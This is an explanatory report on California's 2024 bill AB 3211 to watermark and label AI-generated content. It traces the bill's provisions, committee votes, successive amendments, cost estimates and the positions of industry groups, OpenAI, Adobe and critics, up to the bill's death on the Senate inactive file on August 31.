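# How California's AB 3211, a bill to label AI-generated content, died without a Senate vote in 2024

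## What AB 3211 would have required, and the steps it had to pass

AB 3211 was a 2024 bill in the California Legislature that would have made companies mark the images, audio, video and, at first, text that their AI systems produced, and made online platforms show those marks to the public. The Assembly, the lower house, passed it 62 to 0 on May 22, 2024. Three Senate committees then approved it, but the full Senate never voted on it. On August 31, the last day for passing bills that year, the bill went onto the Senate's inactive file, which is the final entry in its history on FastDemocracy's bill-tracking page, *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024).

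### Purpose and backers

The author of AB 3211, Buffy Wicks, a Democratic member of the Assembly, introduced the bill on February 16, 2024, the last day for new bills. Its sponsor, which in California means the outside group that proposes a bill and campaigns for it, was the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy (CITED), a project of the advocacy group California Common Cause. CalMatters' *AB 3211* (2024) shows that the first version was a placeholder that made harmless wording changes to an unrelated law on website privacy policies, and that amendments on March 21 added the labeling provisions.

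Wicks wanted to reduce the harm from deepfakes, fabricated material that passes for real, according to *California Provenance, Authenticity and Watermarking Standards* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's staff analysis for the bill's first hearing. The harms included financial scams, nonconsensual sexual images, false information about elections and public health, and a general loss of trust in what people see online. Committee staff added recent cases, including calls that thousands of New Hampshire residents received in January 2024, in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice told them not to vote in the state's primary. Staff also cited a fake recording of a Slovak candidate boasting about rigging the 2023 election, which spread days before the vote. The candidate lost, and staff wrote that the recording influenced the election, though the order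 of events alone does not prove this.

Supporters said the bill drew on the European Union's AI Act, a broad law on artificial intelligence. CITED told the committee that regulators who had worked on the Act had contributed to the bill, and that California could drive change nationwide while Congress did nothing. Courage California, another supporter, wrote that the bill "borrows heavily" from the Act.

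Committee staff summarized the plan in three steps: label everything AI makes as fake, label everything cameras record as real, and make platforms display the labels. They saw no real alternative because no tool could reliably detect unmarked AI-made content.

### How a watermark would have worked

Provenance data records where a piece of content came from and how it was made or altered. A watermark is information embedded in the content itself, often imperceptibly, to carry provenance data or mark the content as AI-generated. In a picture, it is usually a statistical pattern in the brightness of certain pixels. Provenance data can also be stored as metadata, a record in the same file as the picture, but metadata is easy to lose. Understanding AI's *California should rethink its broad and sloppily drafted deepfake bill* pointed out that a screenshot copies a picture but not the metadata stored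 under C2PA, an industry standard for such records.

The version of AB 3211 that the Assembly passed would have required the company behind an AI image generator to embed a watermark in each picture as the system produced it. The watermark would have contained the company's name, the system's name and version, the date and time, and which parts of the picture were synthetic. If the picture was too small to hold all of this, the company's name would have taken priority. As far as possible, the company would have had to design the watermark so that a cropped or shrunken copy still showed that the picture was synthetic and who had made it. The company would also have had to offer the public a free decoder, software that reads the watermark.

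The social network would have had to ask the person posting whether the picture was synthetic, read its watermark, and label it as fully synthetic. If the person had removed the watermark, the network would still have had to look for signs of AI generation with state-of-the-art techniques and label what it found. Viewers would have seen the label and could have tapped it to read the provenance data. Someone who found the same picture on a site too small for the bill to cover could have run it through the decoder.

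Committee staff acknowledged that watermarks and metadata have weaknesses. Screenshots, file compression and ordinary editing software can strip both. A forger can also make a genuine photograph appear synthetic by running it through a generator that adds a watermark but otherwise leaves it unchanged. Public decoders make watermarks easier to remove, because anyone can alter a picture slightly, test it, and repeat until the decoder no longer finds the mark. Watermarking works least well on small pieces of content. Staff gave the example of a text watermark that uses the word "banana" ten times, which would go unnoticed in a long document but be obvious in a hundred words.

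### The duties in the text the Assembly passed

The Assembly voted on the version amended on April 18, 2024, which was already narrower than the March draft. At the privacy committee's urging, Wicks had dropped a ban on open-source systems with watermarking that users could remove, and a requirement that platforms disable the accounts of people who posted undisclosed AI content.

The bill would have placed the heaviest duties on generative AI providers, its term for anyone, including individuals, who creates or substantially modifies a generative AI system. From February 1, 2025, their watermarks would have had to be imperceptible and "maximally indelible", which meant as hard to remove as possible using state-of-the-art techniques and relevant industry standards, according to a definition reproduced by CalMatters. Before releasing any new system and every year afterwards, providers would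 also have had to bring in outside experts for red-teaming, in which testers would look for flaws by trying to remove watermarks and to make the system add them falsely to real content. Providers would have had to publish summaries of the results and send full reports to the California Department of Technology. A provider that discovered a vulnerability or failure in its system would have had 24 hours to report it to the department, and would also have had to warn affected parties and other providers at risk of the same problem. The bill set no threshold for how serious the failure had to be.

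Under a separate clause, a provider could keep offering an existing system without watermarking if it either released a decoder that recognized the system's output with at least 99 percent accuracy, as measured by an independent auditor, or published research definitively demonstrating that the system could not produce anything a person might mistake for authentic content. *RTFB California's AB 3211*, a post on the forum LessWrong, called this a flat ban on every existing text or image system worth using, since nobody knew how to build such a decoder. That is somewhat overstated, because the clause covered only systems that lacked watermarking, and a company running its own image generator could have added a watermark and kept offering it. The complaint is stronger for text, because committee staff found it far less clear how anyone should watermark text or audio.

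AB 3211 would have barred websites that host AI systems for download from offering any system that did not place maximally indelible watermarks in its output. This mattered for open-source systems, whose code anyone can change. The bill no longer banned removable watermarking outright, but hosts would still have had to make sure that each system came with watermarking built in. The bill would also have banned distributing software designed to strip watermarks from synthetic content.

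AB 3211 would have required chatbots to tell users that they generated synthetic content, in a notice that stayed visible throughout a text or video conversation or was spoken at the start and end of a phone call. A chatbot would also have needed the user's explicit consent before the conversation began. The bill exempted systems that could not produce content a person might mistake for authentic.

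This version of the bill would have applied to large online platforms from March 1, 2025. It defined these as social networks, messaging services, search engines, advertising networks and similar services with at least 1 million California users in the past year. Platforms would have had to label content as fully synthetic, partially synthetic, authentic, authentic with minor modifications, or without a watermark. If users said they were unsure about their own uploads, the platform would have labeled the material as possibly synthetic. Platforms would also have had to detect and label deceptive AI-written text, and offer people a way to digitally sign authentic work without revealing their identity.

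From January 1, 2026, AB 3211 would have required new cameras, phones and voice recorders sold in California to offer two marks for genuine recordings. The default mark would have named only the manufacturer. Users could also have turned on a second mark that could include their name, the time and details of the device. They could have removed either mark. Manufacturers would have had to offer the same functions on older devices through a software update where technically feasible. Also from January 2026, providers and platforms would have had to produce an annual report on the risks and harms of synthetic content and have independent auditors check it.

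A violation could carry a fine of up to $1 million or 5 percent of the violator's annual global revenue, whichever was greater. Committee staff calculated that Meta, which took in $134 billion in 2023, could have been fined $6.7 billion for a single violation. They suggested a lower maximum, and wondered whether the Department of Technology, which mainly looks after the state government's own computer systems, was the right body to police private companies.

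The department would also have had only 90 days from the date the law took effect to write regulations, including any decision on which technical standards to adopt. If the law had taken effect on January 1, 2025, the deadline would have been about April 1, after the duties of both providers and platforms had begun.

### The route of an Assembly bill

A California bill goes first to one or more policy committees that specialize in its subject. CSQ's *How the Three-Part California Legislative Session Works* (2022) notes that the vast majority of bills then go to the Appropriations Committee, which looks at what they would cost the state. AB 3211 had to go there because it would have given a state department new work.

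Each house's Appropriations Committee places costly bills on a list called the suspense file, then decides at a single hearing which of them may proceed. Bills that stay on the file go no further. The Senate committee put another bill on its suspense file on August 5 that summer and scheduled the deciding hearing for August 15, according to a legislative report from ACSS (2024), an association of state supervisors.

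Bills that pass committee go to the floor, where the full house votes. The state constitution requires a house to read each bill by title on three separate days, unless two thirds of its members agree to skip this. In practice, "third reading" is when a bill can be debated and put to a final vote. AB 3211 needed a simple majority, according to LegiScan's *California Digital Content Provenance Standards* (2024). That meant 21 votes in the 40-member Senate.

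After an Assembly bill passes the Assembly, it must go through the same steps in the Senate, including policy committees, the appropriations committee and a floor vote. If the Senate amends the bill, the Assembly must vote to accept the changes, a step called concurrence, before the bill goes to the governor to be signed or vetoed. Because the Senate amended AB 3211 in June and August, the bill needed a concurrence vote as well as a Senate floor vote.

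A bill can also leave the floor without a vote by going onto the inactive file, where it stays until someone brings it back. According to the California Globe, a bill that leaves the Senate's inactive file returns to second reading, one stage before it can get a final vote. This extra step is a short delay in the middle of a session, but very little time is left for it on the last day.

The California Legislature's *2024 Tentative Legislative Calendar* (2022) set these deadlines for a bill like AB 3211, which began in the Assembly and had a cost to the state:

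| Step | Last day in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Introduction | February 16 |
| Assembly policy committees | April 26 |
| Assembly Appropriations Committee | May 17 |
| Assembly floor vote | May 24 |
| Senate policy committees | July 3 |
| Senate Appropriations Committee | August 16 |
| Amendments on the floor | August 23 |
| Senate floor vote and Assembly concurrence | August 31 |
| Governor's signature or veto | September 30 |

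### Why August 31 was final

The Legislature's own rules, which the two houses can waive, set most of these dates, but the state constitution sets the August 31 deadline. The California Senate's *Senate Daily File* (2024), the official agenda for that day, lists it as the last day for each house to pass bills and cites Article IV, section 10(c). That section, as reproduced in Justia's *California Constitution*, bars either house from passing a bill on or after September 1 of an even-numbered year. The exceptions include bills that call elections, levy taxes or fund the state's usual running expenses, and urgency statutes, which take effect at once and need a two-thirds vote. AB 3211 was none of these. Legislatures elsewhere sometimes "stop the clock" to keep working past a deadline, but California law has no provision for this, according to Capitol Weekly's *Micheli Files*.

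A second constitutional rule requires a bill to be in print and on the internet for at least 72 hours before the vote. The only exception is for public emergencies, according to the Attorney General of California's *Initiative 15-0083* (2015), the official summary of the ballot measure that created the rule. Voters adopted the measure in 2016 as Proposition 54. According to the California Globe, its backers were worried about last-minute rewrites that members had no realistic chance to read. The text of the rule, reprinted in Counsel Stack's *California Constitution*, applies to the bill "in its final form", so every new amendment restarts the count. For a vote by midnight on August 31, the final wording had to be public by midnight on August 28. The last amendments to AB 3211 are dated August 23, well before that deadline.

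California's Legislature works in two-year sessions. A bill introduced in the first year can continue into the second if it passes its own house by January 31, but AB 3211 was introduced in the second year, so it had to pass before that session ended. Under Article IV, section 3, which the California State Assembly's *Constitution of the State of California* (2017) sets out, the session ended automatically at midnight on November 30, 2024, and unpassed bills lapsed with it. Anyone who wanted the same law would have to introduce a new bill in the session that opened on December 2 and take it through both houses.

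## The unanimous vote in the Assembly

Nobody voted against AB 3211 at any stage in the Assembly. The bill sat as a placeholder for five weeks after its introduction on February 16, and then passed within nine weeks of getting its labeling provisions on March 21. The dates come from FastDemocracy and the committee tallies from the floor analysis that CalMatters reproduces:

| Date in 2024 | Stage | Yes | No | No vote recorded |
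|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 16 | Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| April 23 | Judiciary Committee | 10 | 0 | 2 |
| May 16 | Appropriations Committee | 14 | 0 | 1 |
| May 22 | Assembly floor | 62 | 0 | 18 |

The Appropriations Committee put the bill on its suspense file on May 8 and released it on May 16, one day before the deadline. The Department of Technology expected the bill to cost it about $1.1 million in the first year and $1.5 million a year after that, which committee staff described as "low millions". Wicks, the bill's author, chaired the committee, which decided whether the bill could proceed.

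### What committee staff had flagged

Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found serious problems in the March draft and worked with Wicks and the sponsor to replace the whole text. The draft had defined providers to include businesses that only used an AI system and websites that only hosted one, although neither could build watermarking into the system. The April 18 version removed both from the definition. The draft had also required decoders that could check hundreds or thousands of items a minute. Staff thought the cost would leave the market to large companies, so the new version required only a tool that could check one item at a time.

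Staff also objected to the two provisions that Wicks dropped. They believed the ban on removable watermarks would in effect have outlawed open-source releases in California, hurting Meta's Llama 2 and the small businesses that build on such systems. They saw "substantial First Amendment concerns" in the rule on disabling accounts.

The April amendments did not change the fine, which by the staff's calculation could have reached $6.7 billion for Meta. A week later, the Judiciary Committee's staff considered whether the fine would violate the Eighth Amendment's ban on excessive fines. Courts compare the size of a fine with the seriousness of the violation, and $1 million per violation seemed reasonable to the staff given the harms at stake. They were less sure about 5 percent of global revenue and suggested that Wicks drop it. She made no further amendments before the floor vote, so the Assembly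 passed the fine unchanged.

The privacy committee left another question, compelled speech, to the Judiciary Committee. The First Amendment protects a right not to speak, so the state must justify making a company attach a label. Judiciary staff used a test from *Central Hudson*, a 1980 Supreme Court case on commercial speech. In their version, the state must have a substantial interest, and the rule must directly advance that interest and be narrowly tailored to it. Staff concluded that AB 3211 met the test because the state had a strong interest in fighting scams, fake child sexual abuse material and election interference, and labels would help people judge what they saw.

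Their reasoning on the last part of the test was thin. They called watermarking a "relatively simple and easy task" a week after the privacy committee's staff called it "a tricky technology" and warned that it was in its infancy. If watermarking is difficult and expensive, it is harder to argue that the bill placed only a light burden on speech.

Judiciary staff were more worried about Section 230, the federal law that shields online platforms from most liability for what their users post. They thought AB 3211 might survive because it would have punished a platform for failing to label a post, not for the post itself. But they warned that federal courts, which read Section 230 broadly, might still strike down the platform rules. Staff also doubted that labels would change the minds of people already inclined to believe a fake, citing a poll in which a quarter of Americans said the FBI had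 instigated the attack on the US Capitol on January 6, 2021.

### Early opponents and the sponsor's reply

Four business groups opposed the bill from its first hearing: the California Chamber of Commerce (CalChamber) and the technology trade associations TechNet, NetChoice and the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA). They argued that the bill treated all AI-generated content as risky, including art and satire. They also argued that if all of this content carried labels, people would get tired of them and stop noticing them. They wanted lawmakers to regulate the misuse of AI instead.

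In their letter to the Judiciary Committee, also on CalMatters, the groups added technical objections. Researchers at the University of Maryland had broken every watermarking method then available and had planted false watermarks in images. A platform could mark pictures made with its own AI tools, but it could not reliably detect pictures made with another company's. The groups also wrote that no program could watermark text. That claim soon went out of date when Google announced on May 14, eight days before the floor vote, that its SynthID system could watermark text. The announcement did not settle whether a text watermark would survive editing.

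Part of the letter was already out of date. It said the bill would encourage platforms to use spyware, because the March draft allowed them to examine a user's typing rhythm and match accounts to SIM cards. Wicks had deleted those passages on April 18, five days before the hearing.

CITED, the sponsor, replied that the bill did not lock companies into any one technology. It said they would have to keep up with the best available methods and could comply by following emerging standards such as C2PA. It is doubtful that AI providers could have complied this way, because C2PA metadata is easily lost and the bill required maximally indelible watermarks. The argument is more convincing for camera makers, whose marks only had to be compatible with widely used standards.

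CITED also argued that the bill's overlap with the EU's AI Act would make compliance easier, since technology companies had already helped to negotiate the Act. The overlap was limited. The passages of the Act that Senate staff later quoted require machine-readable marks only "as far as this is technically feasible", and require visible disclosure for deepfakes. AB 3211 would have required platforms to label human work as well, so the complaint about label fatigue applied more strongly to it than to the European law. CITED did not address that complaint in the letters the committees quoted.

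Six more groups, including the labor union SEIU California, had joined the supporters by the Judiciary hearing, while the list of opponents stayed the same. Oakland Privacy, a privacy advocacy group, registered as "support if amended" on April 16 but opposed the bill by the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing on June 18. According to that committee's analysis, the group objected to the bill's "expansive scope" and wanted Wicks to focus on particularly troublesome content and use wording that did not favor any one technology. Its position on scope had moved close to that of the business groups. The April analysis does not list the changes Oakland Privacy had asked for, but the June text still had broad labeling rules and required watermarks.

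### What 62 to 0 meant

The Assembly has 80 members, and in May 2024 it had 62 Democrats and 18 Republicans. The roll call divides them like this:

| | Yes | No | No vote recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 57 | 0 | 5 |
| Republicans | 5 | 0 | 13 |

The five Republicans who voted yes were Alanis, Chen, Davies, Dixon and Waldron. The five Democrats with no recorded vote were Calderon, Cervantes, Friedman, Holden and Luz Rivas. The bill needed 41 votes regardless of how many members voted, so withholding a vote had the same effect as voting no. Most Republicans therefore did not help pass AB 3211, and the Democrats could have passed it without any Republican votes.

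The roll call does not distinguish members who were absent from those who withheld their votes because they disagreed. Three of the 13 Republicans who recorded no vote, Sanchez, Jim Patterson and Joe Patterson, had voted for the bill in committee, Sanchez twice. They may have changed their minds or been away. Calderon, a Democrat, also voted yes in committee and recorded no vote on the floor.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi on Substack, asked how a bill he considered so bad could have passed unanimously. He guessed that committee chairs and a few others can block bills, but that most members "will vote for pretty much anything" and count on Governor Gavin Newsom to veto the bad ones. He concluded that a unanimous vote like this means much less than it seems to.

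His guess about members fits the Democrats, 92 percent of whom voted yes, much better than the Republicans, 28 percent of whom did. Even for the Democrats, one roll call cannot show that they would vote for almost anything without a comparison with their votes on other bills. His point about chairs fits well, because Wicks herself chaired the committee with the most power to stop a costly bill.

The vote gives no evidence of whether members were relying on Newsom. They could just as well have expected Wicks to fix the bill in the Senate. Judiciary staff had suggested changes for her to consider if the bill advanced, and she began amending it again on June 10, less than three weeks after the vote.

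Members may also have known little about the bill's problems. The floor analysis, a short summary that staff prepare for the full Assembly, gave the formula for the fine but left out the Meta calculation and the constitutional warnings. It did not mention the clause on existing AI systems, which Mowshowitz thought would ban nearly all of them. Its opposition section contained only the argument about label fatigue.

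The bill drew little outside criticism. Dean Ball wrote in *California's Other Big AI Bill* that Sacramento regularly passes important bills with little public debate. People in AI had concentrated on SB 1047, Senator Scott Wiener's AI safety bill, and Ball admitted that he had probably contributed to this by ignoring other bills.

### Ball, Mowshowitz and the texts they read

Ball, a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, published one version of his critique in his own newsletter and another in Understanding AI. Both quote a requirement that Wicks added on June 10 and give a start date of July 1, 2026, which first appeared in the June 24 text. He was therefore reading that text, and must have written before August 22, when Wicks replaced it.

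Mowshowitz quoted mainly from the April 18 text, which the Assembly had passed. But his definition of a large online platform includes words that Wicks added on June 24, and he quotes Ball, so he too was writing more than a month after the Assembly vote. By then Wicks had deleted the clause requiring a 99 percent accurate decoder for existing systems without watermarks, extended the deadline for reporting failures from 24 hours to 96, and replaced the revenue-based fine with a maximum of $500,000. His complaints on these points were fair criticism of what the Assembly had approved, but they no longer applied to the bill before the Senate.

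The June text still had no exemption for older systems, but it gave companies two years to add watermarks to them. Ball was concerned about what would happen if the industry agreed on a standard by July 2026 and someone invented a stronger watermark in January 2027. The bill did not specify whether everyone had to switch, or by when. The bill also had no minimum size, so it would have covered a graduate student whose small model generated DNA sequences. Adding a watermark to a DNA sequence could mean changing the organism's genome.

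Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run them. The bill would have barred websites from hosting systems that lacked watermarking, and Ball concluded that this would make every open-weight model on the internet effectively unlawful. He was more cautious in Understanding AI, where he noted that the bill regulated "systems" and never made clear whether a model counted as one. If models did count, he thought Hugging Face, a popular site for sharing them, might have to remove most of its generative models.

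The critics' best-founded objection was to the requirement added on June 10. Providers would have had to keep a searchable public database containing a digital fingerprint (a code that identifies a particular item) for everything their systems produced that people might mistake for human work. Open-weight developers could not do this, because they cannot see what other people generate on their own computers. Mowshowitz added that the bill did not settle who was responsible if someone modified a model and removed its watermark. He guessed that it would be the person who made the change, but thought the doubt alone could discourage releases.

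Ball compared the chatbot notices to the cookie banners on European websites, because users would have had to acknowledge them at the start of every conversation, even with Apple's assistant Siri. Mowshowitz agreed that people should know when they are talking to an AI, but hoped that an exemption for systems nobody would mistake for a human might cover Siri. The April text included that exemption, but Wicks had removed it on June 10, so Ball was right about the bill then in the Senate.

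Mowshowitz also objected to labels on human work. The April text required spoken labels at the beginning and end of audio clips, and he pointed out that this would apply to recordings of real people too.

Ball feared that labels could help deceivers. Someone could strip the watermark from a fake and upload it as genuine, and he expected that the platform would then label it authentic. Under the June text, however, a platform that could not detect any provenance data had to label the item as of unknown provenance rather than authentic. Ball still supported the bill's aim, and suggested that Wicks shelve it for the session and return the next year with a narrower bill.

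## Senate committees and the August rewrite

On June 5, 2024, the Senate sent AB 3211 to its Judiciary Committee and its Governmental Organization Committee. Both approved the bill in June, and the Appropriations Committee followed in August. Nobody had voted against the bill in the Assembly, but two senators did so in each committee, according to the tallies on CalMatters:

| Date in 2024 | Committee | Yes | No | No vote recorded | Senators who voted no |
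|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 18 | Judiciary | 8 | 2 | 1 | Wilk, Niello |
| June 25 | Governmental Organization | 10 | 2 | 4 | Wilk, Seyarto |
| August 15 | Appropriations | 4 | 2 | 1 | Jones, Seyarto |

All the senators who voted no were Republicans, and all who voted yes were Democrats at the time. The vote was closest in the seven-member Appropriations Committee, where one fewer yes vote would have left the bill without a majority.

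### What the policy committees examined

Wicks amended the bill on June 10, eight days before the Senate Judiciary Committee's hearing. The committee's staff reported that several groups had not had time to work through the bill's many provisions. Staff also relayed doubts about whether the technology was ready. Many existing tools made errors, such as flagging genuine content as AI-generated, and people could sometimes remove or hide the marks.

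Wicks replied that the bill was a first step and did not require perfection. She argued that watermarking, combined with "behavioral analysis", red-teaming and disclosure, would make deception much harder. The mention of behavioral analysis was out of date, because in April she had deleted the passages on analyzing users' behavior.

Staff called the fines "extremely excessive", and Wicks agreed to cut them. The new maximum was $500,000 for an intentional or grossly negligent violation and $50,000 for any other. Meta's maximum fine for a single violation fell from about $6.7 billion to $500,000. However, the bill did not define a single violation, so a platform that failed to label thousands of posts might still have faced very large total fines.

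Wicks also agreed to move every start date to July 1, 2026. Senate staff wrote that the delay would give the technology time to improve and let the Legislature adjust the law in 2025, before anyone had to comply. Both changes entered the bill on June 24. Senate staff did not discuss the First Amendment or Section 230, which Assembly staff had examined in April.

The Governmental Organization Committee took up the bill a week later. Its staff noted that two other bills that year also dealt with provenance data. One was SB 942, a narrower bill on AI developers by Senator Josh Becker, who later voted for AB 3211 in the Appropriations Committee. The other, AB 1791, would have made social media companies strip personal details from provenance data but keep the information about how the content was made. Staff did not explain how the three bills would work together, and the committee passed AB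 3211 without amendments.

The trade associations told the committee that "state-of-the-art techniques", a standard the bill used repeatedly, had no legal meaning. They also softened their earlier claim that no program could watermark text, now describing text watermarking as "still in its infancy" and the requirement as nearly impossible to meet.

The June 24 text also set a deadline for regulations that would have passed more than a year before the requirement to write them applied. Wicks had postponed the whole chapter until July 2026, including that requirement, but had left the Department of Technology's 90-day deadline unchanged.

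### The cost estimate

The Senate Appropriations Committee put AB 3211 on its suspense file on August 5 and released it unamended on August 15, one day before the deadline. Its staff estimated that the bill could cost the Department of Technology "tens of millions of dollars annually". The department's own list of what it needed, in the same analysis, comes to much less:

| | First year | Each later year |
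|---|---|---|
| Permanent and temporary staff | $500,000 (2 positions) | $2,100,000 (12 positions) |
| Outside consultants | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Recruiting and training AI specialists | $500,000 | $400,000 |
| Total | $1,600,000 | $3,100,000 |

The department warned that it might struggle to recruit AI specialists because private employers paid them two to three times the state's top salaries. Hiring consultants instead would cost two to three times as much as using state employees. But even tripling the entire budget for a later year would bring it to only $9.3 million.

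Staff did not explain the gap. They may have counted other costs, such as enforcement, or made a mistake. The continuing cost on the department's list was roughly double the department's spring estimate, a much smaller increase than from "low millions" to tens of millions.

The bill passed the committee responsible for costs despite the estimate, which staff repeated in their floor analyses of the August 22 and August 23 versions. By then, Wicks had removed some of the department's duties, so it no longer had to write regulations or handle urgent reports of watermark failures. The new text also created a fund for fines, which the Legislature could use to pay for enforcement.

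### Five versions of the bill

The marked-up texts on LegiScan and CalMatters show how the main requirements changed:

| | April 18 | June 10 | June 24 | August 22 | August 23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-written text covered | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Required mark | Maximally indelible watermark | Maximally indelible watermark | Maximally indelible watermark | Provenance data that is difficult to remove | Provenance data that is difficult to remove or disassociate |
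| Platforms covered | 1 million California users in a year | 1 million in a year | 1 million in a year | 2 million a month | 2 million a month |
| Time to report a failure | 24 hours | 96 hours | 96 hours | No separate report | No separate report |
| Time to send test results to the state | 6 months | 6 months | 6 months | 90 days | 90 days |
| Platform labels | Synthetic, authentic or in between | Same, plus "unknown provenance" | Same as June 10 | Any provenance data found, or "unknown provenance" | Same as August 22 |
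| Start date | February 2025 to January 2026 | February 2025 to January 2026 | July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 | July 1, 2026 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million or 5% of global revenue | $1 million or 5% of global revenue | $500,000 | $500,000 | $100,000 |

The June 10 version relaxed some duties and added others. It would have required companies to report only "material" failures related to watermarks or provenance data, and platforms to question users only about uploads without readable provenance data. Cameras would no longer include personal information in their marks by default. Wicks also added a database for platforms, separate from the public one for AI providers. A platform that could detect deceptive content without a proper watermark would have had to store the content's digital fingerprint there, where other platforms and the Department of Technology could look it up.

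On August 22, Wicks replaced almost the entire text. The new version covered only images, audio and video. It applied to AI providers only if their systems were publicly available to Californians and could produce content that a reasonable person would wrongly believe showed real people, places, objects or events. It dropped both databases, the chatbot notices and the audited risk reports.

The rewrite also let companies use metadata, a digital signature or a fingerprint that linked the content to a separate record, instead of a watermark. It required them to make the provenance data difficult to remove, with difficulty judged partly by accepted industry standards. This made it easier to comply by using C2PA metadata. On August 23, Wicks added the words "or disassociate", apparently because a screenshot easily separates a picture from its metadata.

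AI providers could offer another company's detection tool instead of building their own. They could also restrict access to a decoder for security reasons, which addressed the Assembly staff's concern that public decoders would help people defeat watermarks. Providers had to test a new marking method before its general release, but they no longer had to test every new AI system, repeat the tests each year, or use outside experts. One of the few changes that made the bill stricter was a shorter deadline for sending test results to the state.

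For open-weight models, the most important change was to the rules for hosting sites. The June text barred these sites from offering systems that did not add maximally indelible watermarks. The August text required them to make sure, as far as possible, that a system allowed its provider to add provenance data. Under this rule, a site like Hugging Face could probably have kept many more models. Developers' duties remained unclear, because they still had to mark their systems' output even when other people ran the models on their own computers. The bill still had no minimum company size.

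Platforms no longer had to look for AI-generated content that carried no marks. They had to show any machine-readable provenance data they found in synthetic content, and label uploads without readable data as having unknown provenance. A genuine old photograph and a fake with its marks removed would have received the same label. The clause also referred only to "content", so read literally, it might have covered ordinary written posts, even though the rest of the bill no longer covered text.

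The bill would also have required platforms to add their own name and the time of publication to what people posted. For music, platforms would have had to display the artist, track and copyright holder on screen instead of using spoken labels. Services that mainly offered professionally made television, films or games were exempt.

The final version on LegiScan, dated August 23, let AI providers refuse to share test results with universities if disclosure would weaken their security. It also lowered the maximum fine to $100,000 for intentional or grossly negligent violations and $25,000 for others. Senate staff wrote that the August 22 changes had "substantially narrowed and restructured" the bill.

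### The companies that supported it

Adobe, OpenAI and Digimarc joined the Senate's list of supporters between August 15 and August 25. Digimarc and Steg.AI, an earlier supporter, both sell watermarking technology, so they had a commercial interest in the bill.

Tong (2024) reported on OpenAI's letter to Wicks for Reuters in *OpenAI supports California AI bill requiring 'watermarking' of synthetic content*. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, wrote that new technology and standards could help people avoid confusing human work with "photorealistic AI-generated content". He also stressed that transparency was important in an election year. The word "photorealistic" had been added to the bill's statement of purpose in the August 22 version. The shared wording and the dates of the two lists suggest that OpenAI was supporting the rewritten bill, though it may have seen a draft before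 August 22.

Adobe's support is easier to explain, because it had helped found C2PA, whose metadata the August text accepted as a possible form of marking. Anne Perkins, Adobe's director of policy and government relations, said the company had also given technical advice on the bill (Jackson, 2024, *OpenAI, Microsoft, and Adobe Back California’s AI Watermarking Bill*). OpenAI had already announced that it would add C2PA metadata to its images, so it too had a head start on complying.

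Microsoft's position is less certain. Jackson wrote on August 28 that the company had sent a letter of support, which the news site TechCrunch had seen. But Microsoft does not appear on the Senate list that staff verified on August 25, or on CalMatters' list of positions on the bill.

Microsoft's letter may have arrived after August 25, since staff did not publish a later list, or it may have gone to Wicks without Microsoft formally registering its support. The lists could also omit letters. Jackson reported that the software trade group BSA wrote to the Assembly privacy committee in April to object to the bill, but that committee's analysis does not list BSA among the opponents. Microsoft probably supported AB 3211, but the evidence is a press report about a letter, whereas Adobe and OpenAI are on the official record.

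Kobie's *OpenAI pledges support for AI watermarking rules* names Microsoft, Adobe and OpenAI as members of BSA. The group had called the bill "unworkable", partly because of the short deadlines for reporting failures, but did not oppose watermarks altogether. It also objected to the range of content covered and the requirement to provide detection tools. By August 23, Wicks had removed the requirement for urgent reports, narrowed the range of content and allowed companies to use someone else's detection tool. These changes help explain why some of BSA's members came to support the bill.

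### The groups that stayed opposed

The four trade associations that had opposed AB 3211 since April remained against it. In a letter to the Judiciary Committee's chair on June 11, TechNet (2024) and its allies said they shared the aim of making online content more trustworthy but called the requirements too prescriptive and technically infeasible. On August 26, three days after the final amendments, TechNet (2024) thanked Wicks for her conversations with the industry and repeated the criticism word for word.

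The Senate's floor analysis of the final bill repeated the associations' argument that platforms could not reliably detect content made with other companies' AI tools. The associations wanted the law to treat such content differently from content made with a platform's own tools.

This was a strong objection to the June text, which required platforms to search for AI-generated content even when it had no watermark. It was weaker against the August text, which let a platform use the "unknown provenance" label when it found nothing readable. Staff had copied the passage from their June analysis. The associations still had reason to object on behalf of platforms, which would have had to process and label a vast number of ordinary uploads, while OpenAI and Adobe would mainly have had to mark the output of their own systems.

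Oakland Privacy also remained on the list of opponents, although the August rewrite brought the bill closer to what the group had requested in June. It limited AI providers' duties to realistic content and accepted several kinds of marking. But it did not limit the bill to harmful uses, so harmless but realistic pictures still needed a mark. The group may have objected to that, or it may not have updated its position.

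### Mowshowitz and OpenAI's two positions

Zvi Mowshowitz, who had earlier considered AB 3211 disastrous, found the August text vastly better. He welcomed the removal of the rules on text, the repeated audio notices and the requirement for users to label everything they posted. He still opposed the bill because he did not think deepfakes were a big enough problem to justify the remaining inconvenience, or the risk that the law would prove broader than it looked. He thought the federal government could act if deepfakes became worse, and that acting slightly late would not matter much. But he accepted that someone more worried about fake audio and video could reasonably support the bill.

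Mowshowitz suggested three reasons for OpenAI's support. The company might have hoped Governor Newsom would sign AB 3211 instead of SB 1047, the AI safety bill, if he felt pressure to sign something. It might have expected AB 3211 to burden its competitors more than itself. Or it might have thought the bill was a good idea, though Mowshowitz doubted this was the main reason.

The idea that OpenAI wanted to burden its competitors fits the earlier version of the bill better than the August version. Mowshowitz pointed out that OpenAI had an unreleased watermarking system that the company had measured as 99.9 percent effective, but the system marked text, which the August version did not cover. OpenAI's work with C2PA could still have made compliance easier for it than for some rivals, although Adobe, Google and Microsoft had also helped to develop the standard. The suggestion about SB 1047 is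 a guess about strategy, and the published parts of Kwon's letter contain no evidence for or against it.

Mowshowitz also accused OpenAI of inconsistency for supporting AB 3211 while opposing SB 1047, which would have required developers to test some of their models for safety. OpenAI had said that such rules should come from the federal government. Mowshowitz argued that AB 3211 would also have affected companies far outside California, so the same objection applied to it.

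OpenAI answered that states had a role in matters such as labeling AI-generated content. Its argument against SB 1047 concerned the most advanced models, which it said affected national security and the country's ability to compete. That argument did not rule out all state regulation of AI, so the two positions did not strictly contradict each other. Mowshowitz was right, however, that both bills would in practice have set rules for much of the country. He also doubted that states should handle deepfakes if they should not handle the prevention of biological or nuclear attacks.

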